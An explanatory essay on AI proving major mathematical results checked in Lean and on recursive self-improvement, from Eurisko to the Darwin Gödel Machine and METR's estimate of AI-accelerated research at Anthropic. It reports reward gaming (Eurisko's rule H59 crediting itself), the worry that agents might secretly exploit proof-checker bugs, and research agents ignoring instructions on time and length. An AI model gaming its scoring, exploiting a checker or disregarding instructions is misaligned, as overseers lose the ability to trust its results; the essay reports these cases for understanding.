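Google DeepMind's result of December 2026 is about number systems in which some numbers may factorise in more than one way. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factorises into primes only as 2 × 3. If we allow numbers built from √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorisation. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that one part of the class group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. Its size is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on), so the average would be 2 if, for example, the size were 1 in three-quarters of the systems and 5 in the rest.

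Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971 but could not get further. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that two frameworks for teams of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, proved the case of 5 running on an internal version of Gemini 4. One mathematician, Carlo Pagano, worked with them. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), Cogentic generated the arguments and wrote the Lean versions of the main theorems.

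People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note at length. In it, Alpöge writes that he set the direction by combining two ideas that had worked in a toy problem, and found the right setting for them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier proof of a related statement relies on functions that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers offer no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating this repeated vanishing with a very long chain of transformations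 called theta lifts.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. An earlier attempt also suggests this. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked, but had found a lesser new result along the way. Better models and other people's discoveries that autumn may also explain why the later attempt succeeded, so comparing the two doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed.

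| Result | System | Human guidance | Part played by Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 9/4 | Internal OpenAI model | Not public | Checks the value of the exponent |
| 5-torsion case of Cohen–Lenstra | Teams of agents on an internal Gemini 4 | One collaborating mathematician | Checks the main theorems |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Months of direction by a specialist | Contains the only complete published proof |

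AlphaProof used Lean's verdicts as its training signal. In these three cases, Lean certified the finished proofs, but the companies have said little about how much the models trained against it or how often they used it while searching.

### What the checker does and does not settle

The Riemann proof shows how much now depends on the checker. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas without a single comment, and that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages. No one could have refereed a proof of that length. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement and not a subtly different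 one, and several independent checkers accept it.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits this kind of verification with "completely eliminating" specious reasoning. That is fair for the proof, but if the statement is formalized incorrectly, Lean will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. This is why people read the definitions behind the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

The kernel is also software, and a strong optimiser might find a bug in it before finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry that agents would secretly exploit one. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unasked, but the worry still led developers to write more checkers. One of them, Breitner's own con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it was ready just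 in time for the Riemann proof.

### Which came first, the breadth or the mathematics

AlphaTensor, in 2022, started without human text and only ever played one game. Two years later, AlphaProof started with human text and proofs, and used Gemini to translate problems, guess answers and invent variants, but it could still write only Lean. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini itself proposed the candidate solutions. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, writing its proofs in ordinary language.

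Specialised provers also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that did well on the 2025 Putnam competition. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Yet Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, a general coding agent, with access to Lean. According to a comment in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, researchers used to run AlphaZero-style search over translated problems, but now they teach a language model to write Lean and let it reason freely between checks.

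By August 2026, a model that was close to being a product was doing research mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes its results to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, and puts the cost of the tokens used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Astra is a general model, as are Claude and Gemini.

The narrow provers stayed narrow, but general language models became strong at mathematics. Their breadth came from human text, and training against checkers probably accounts for much of their mathematical skill. The pass@k dispute over whether such training adds abilities or draws out latent ones applies here too, but outsiders can't run the pass@k test on these models because the companies do not release the versions from before the training.

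### Work that no program can mark

If practice on checkable problems made a model better at everything else, a narrow self-improvement loop would produce general capability, though in a model that was already broad. The evidence that this happens is weaker than the results in mathematics might suggest.

No program marked the written proofs of OpenAI's olympiad model at the competition, but OpenAI may have trained the model directly on work that is hard to verify. If so, its gold medal is weak evidence of what transfers from easily verified work. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer credits the achievement to general techniques that included ways of handling hard-to-verify tasks. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that everything they did also had to be useful for building better general models.

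In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, the gains carried over fairly well to other reasoning and to tasks such as following instructions, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at those tasks. The transfer is real, but software can also mark most of the tests used to measure it.

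DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a required format. The model became much better at reasoning, but its writing became hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding readable examples and models trained to predict what people prefer, so the training no longer relied only on checks of correctness and format.

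Mathematics, too, includes work that an automatic checker can't mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems whose solutions are hard to judge without expert review. Errors do get through when proofs haven't been checked in Lean. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error.

Models' ability to explain their proofs lags further behind. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. Models found an argument that thousands of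 specialists had missed, and Lean's kernel accepted every step, but days after its release they still could not explain to those specialists why it works. Some of that delay is surely because the argument draws on half a century of number theory. A model trained mainly for correctness would also have had little practice at explaining its reasoning clearly.

Yudkowsky draws a bolder conclusion in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI.

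## Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI that does AI research

Improving an AI system can be a testable task if someone chooses how to score the result. A loop that is good at this task could then improve the system that does the improving, which is called recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve took a small step of this kind when it sped up part of Gemini's training, but the idea is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a program whose rules for making discoveries could rewrite one another, and by 1981 it was competing against people.

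### Eurisko's rules about rules

Eurisko was the successor to AM, a program Lenat had built to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for promising concepts, but it could not invent new heuristics.

Eurisko stores rules, numbers and warships alike as records with named entries, one of which rates the item's worth from 0 to 1,000. A rule can therefore change another rule just as it would change a warship. The program chooses a broad topic, such as games or number theory, then a task within it, and then a rule that might help with the task. Afterwards it reviews what worked and adjusts its records.

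Lenat's *EURISKO* describes one heuristic, or rule, acting on another. Under one heuristic, an operation with many past successes is worth generalising. Eurisko applied this to a heuristic called H12 and changed an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version seemed relevant far more often than H12, but on closer inspection it applied to no additional cases. Eurisko deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and tried them out. It kept one that forbids replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko had improved its method of making rules, so this was recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale.

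### The war game

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes the national championship, held in California on the July 4 weekend of 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 features to choose, such as the thickness of its armour. With ten options for each feature, a single ship has 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

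Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game, and Eurisko simulated battles between fleets. After each battle it compared the two fleets, proposed rules that might explain the result, and tested them against other battles. It started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships and ended with 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire while its opponent had 15, and it finished the opponent off in the fifth exchange.

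Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. It designed the new fleet with the help of a rule it had learned in 1981, that the best design is usually near an extreme but not at it. Some of what it had learned therefore transferred, but only to another version of the same game.

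Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for these wins and Eurisko 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he went through its output, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not expect such tricks to help a real navy.

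### Rules that gamed the program

Eurisko also found loopholes in itself. A new rule called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat at first could not see why. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could change any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat had to make a small part of the program that they could not change.

Eurisko also made a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. The rule applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it early on.

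Lenat had also stored the program's main control procedure as editable records, hoping that Eurisko would improve it, but Eurisko's changes always caused bugs. Eurisko could therefore improve some of its rules, but not the procedure that determined which rules to run.

### Why Eurisko stalled

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat thought AM's early success had depended on the programming language LISP, in which many mathematical ideas can be written briefly. A LISP test for a set of sets takes only a few lines, and replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew to half a page, and simple changes to them seldom produced anything useful.

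Heuristics were even harder to vary, because the code for one could run to more than a page. Lenat divided each heuristic into many short entries of standard types, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then often produced good heuristics. But Eurisko needed about one new type of entry for every seven heuristics it found, and it seldom invented useful types for a new field by itself. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to elementary mathematics.

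Lenat saw another limit in any program that learns from a simulator. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program might rediscover Newton's laws, but it will not find Einstein's.

AM once made superintelligent machines seem close, but Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Eurisko was unusually broad for its time and was applied in eight fields, including circuit design and biological evolution. However, people had to supply the basic concepts of each field before the program could explore it.

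### From proof to testing

Eurisko could damage itself because it tried changes without knowing whether they would help. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that would avoid this. It would rewrite its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the change would increase its expected reward. It could also rewrite the code that searches for proofs, on the same condition.

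The guarantee is too demanding for real systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup can confuse an agent in another, even if it seems bound to help, and in practice nobody can prove in advance how a language model will respond. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore requires no proof and tests each change on programming problems instead.

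The system works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and the surrounding code, which gives the model its tools and instructions. A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. An agent's chance is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to how many children it has that can still edit code. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has four such children is therefore about as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20 per cent and has two.
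2. **Find a weakness.** The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. **Write the change.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test the child.** On the SWE-bench test, the child first attempts ten problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the best agents go on to 140 more.
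5. **Update the archive.** The system keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step lets the search recover from changes that lower an agent's score. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues make the loop recursive by choosing coding as the task. An agent changes itself by writing code, so they expect a better coder to be better at improving itself. Playing better chess, by contrast, does not help a chess program write a better training procedure.

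### What the coding agents gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench requires an agent to fix problems in real software projects, while Polyglot contains smaller tasks in several programming languages. They then tried the best agents with different language models and on the test not used to develop them.

| Agent and test | Starting agent | Best agent |
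|---|---|---|
| Developed and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

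The best Polyglot agent did better on the tasks used to select it than on the full test. It scored 38 per cent on the selection set of up to 50 tasks and 30.7 per cent on the full test, which includes many tasks not used for selection. The lower score is still more than double the starting score.

Most of the changes were to how the agent used its model. The starting agent could view or replace only whole files, while later versions could view particular lines and replace short passages. Later versions also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best one.

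To see whether the recursion mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The agents it produced could get better at the test, but they never produced new agents themselves. This version improved at first, then soon levelled off. Another version had no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The full system did better than both. The first comparison supports the claim that better coders make better improvements, but a run on SWE-bench is expensive and takes about two weeks, so it is hard to tell how much results vary by chance.

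The improvements transferred well within programming. An agent developed only on Python tasks also did much better than the starting agent in other languages. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench, which would be nine problems out of 200. All of the tests involved only code.

The language model limits how far the process can go. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting agent's code, but almost ten points higher with the improved code. That code let the newer model use abilities it already had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could change those abilities by rewriting the scripts that train the model, but this would require far more computing.

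People also chose the test problems and designed the archive and the method of selecting parents. For a coding agent, as for H59, changing how the system awards credit might be easier than earning it. Keeping the selection procedure outside the code that agents can edit removes one way of doing that.

### The successors of 2026

Several later systems relax one of these restrictions. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how productive all their descendants are. Suppose one agent scores 45 per cent but its descendants average 40, while another scores 35 per cent and its descendants average 50. Choosing by the agents' own scores would favour the first, but the second is probably the better parent. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem, so it doesn't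 need a separate development run.

Hyperagents goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents improved performance in more than one field. Lenat wanted the same thing when he made Eurisko's control procedure editable. The main difference is that a language model now writes the changes, having learned from a vast amount of human code which ones are likely to work. Eurisko made simple edits without this knowledge.

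### The laboratory as a loop

When a company uses its AI models to build their successors, the self-improvement loop is much larger. It can change the models' weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do, but it also includes the company's staff, computers and money.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such company from the inside in unusual detail. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

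Anthropic believes that both figures overstate the gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used standard economic models to calculate that eight times as much code, if each line is as useful as before, would mean coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

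The most impressive results come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

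Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent when it came from Mythos Preview. The increase is a sign of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

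By September, Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development on its models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

### METR's estimate

More code and faster experiments are useful only if they lead to better models sooner. METR tried to measure this directly and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models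 for the work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Measure | Increase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 |
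| Staff's estimate of their own output | 4 times | With AI and without it, March 2026 |
| Growth of model scores | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 with the period before |

The increase is smaller for measures closer to the final product. The measures cover different periods, but the pattern makes sense because a new model also depends on choosing good experiments and having enough computers to run them.

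METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

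METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

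Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The assessment is better evidence than a company's own survey, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

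The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

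### Research without a score to raise

The tests behind METR's estimate mostly have clear answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without clear answers. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The agent had to answer each question with a paper of its own, which the original authors then graded.

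The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question they had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits, their own computer and full web access. They handled all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They also ignored instructions about exploration time and paper length, and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

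The agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the authors later found. Lack of criticism was therefore not the main problem. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings, when a good researcher would have recognised that the approach had failed and started again.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

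Agents also struggle to find questions worth asking. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose a question and produced a complete paper on it without research input from people. AI reviewers thought some of the papers might suit a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. The kind of research the agent did also depended on the one or two sentences people had written to describe the area.

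These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The agents that closed 97 per cent of the supervision gap could see their score rise or fall after each experiment, so they knew when to abandon an idea. The NeurIPS questions came with no such score. In Anthropic's daily work, people can supply the missing judgement, so AI can speed up research considerably before it can direct a project alone.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

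An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a single doubling of the rate of progress would not be enough. Suppose the speed of research doubles after every advance equal to a year of progress at the old rate. The first advance takes 12 months, the next takes six, then three, and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months however many there are. But if each advance is also twice as hard to make as the one before, every one takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if research speeds up faster than the problems get harder.

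Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's measurement of how much faster progress has become does not establish that it will keep speeding up, though Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

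Anthropic describes several possible bottlenecks. Chips, electricity or computing capacity could run short, and people might be unable to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Giving AI the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one may require a new idea, not just more training. But Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. It argues that AI advances mostly by small steps, in which someone scales up a method, sees what breaks and fixes it, and that Claude is already good at this. On this view, progress would still compound even if people supplied all the judgement, because each person would direct far more work.

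Forecasts differ widely. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, according to Futunn, an investors' news service.

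The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Mathematics is good evidence that AI can master a difficult intellectual field quickly, so Patel had reason to shorten the forecast. It is weaker evidence about research in general, because no program can check whether a research question was worth asking the way Lean can check a proof. Much of AI development does have measurable results, such as training speed or test scores. The shorter forecasts are more plausible if this work drives most progress, but if progress depends mainly on choosing research directions, the NeurIPS experiment supports the longer ones, at least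 until newer models do better.

### What the "self" is

Forecasts differ partly because people define recursive self-improvement differently. ABC News notes that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require AI to do the whole job alone. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that, by the looser definition, it has been going on for years, since each generation of models has helped people write the code for the next.

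Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In Eurisko it was a collection of rules, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine it is the code around a fixed language model. At Anthropic, it would have to include the employees who set goals and judge results, and the computers the company buys. Anthropic's models help the company improve them faster, which is different from a model improving itself.

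Salvaggio doubts that the loop would work without people. The agents in a group are usually copies of one model, so they may all converge on the same kinds of task. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. To avoid this, the system would need a source of variety and a way to change the signal that guides it. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment did get stuck, but they had received useful criticism from outside and failed to act on it. Better signals would therefore not be enough unless the agents also learned to use them.

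Unlike Eurisko, the more recent loops start with language models that are already general, so even if Anthropic's loop accelerates, it will not show how a narrow system can become general.
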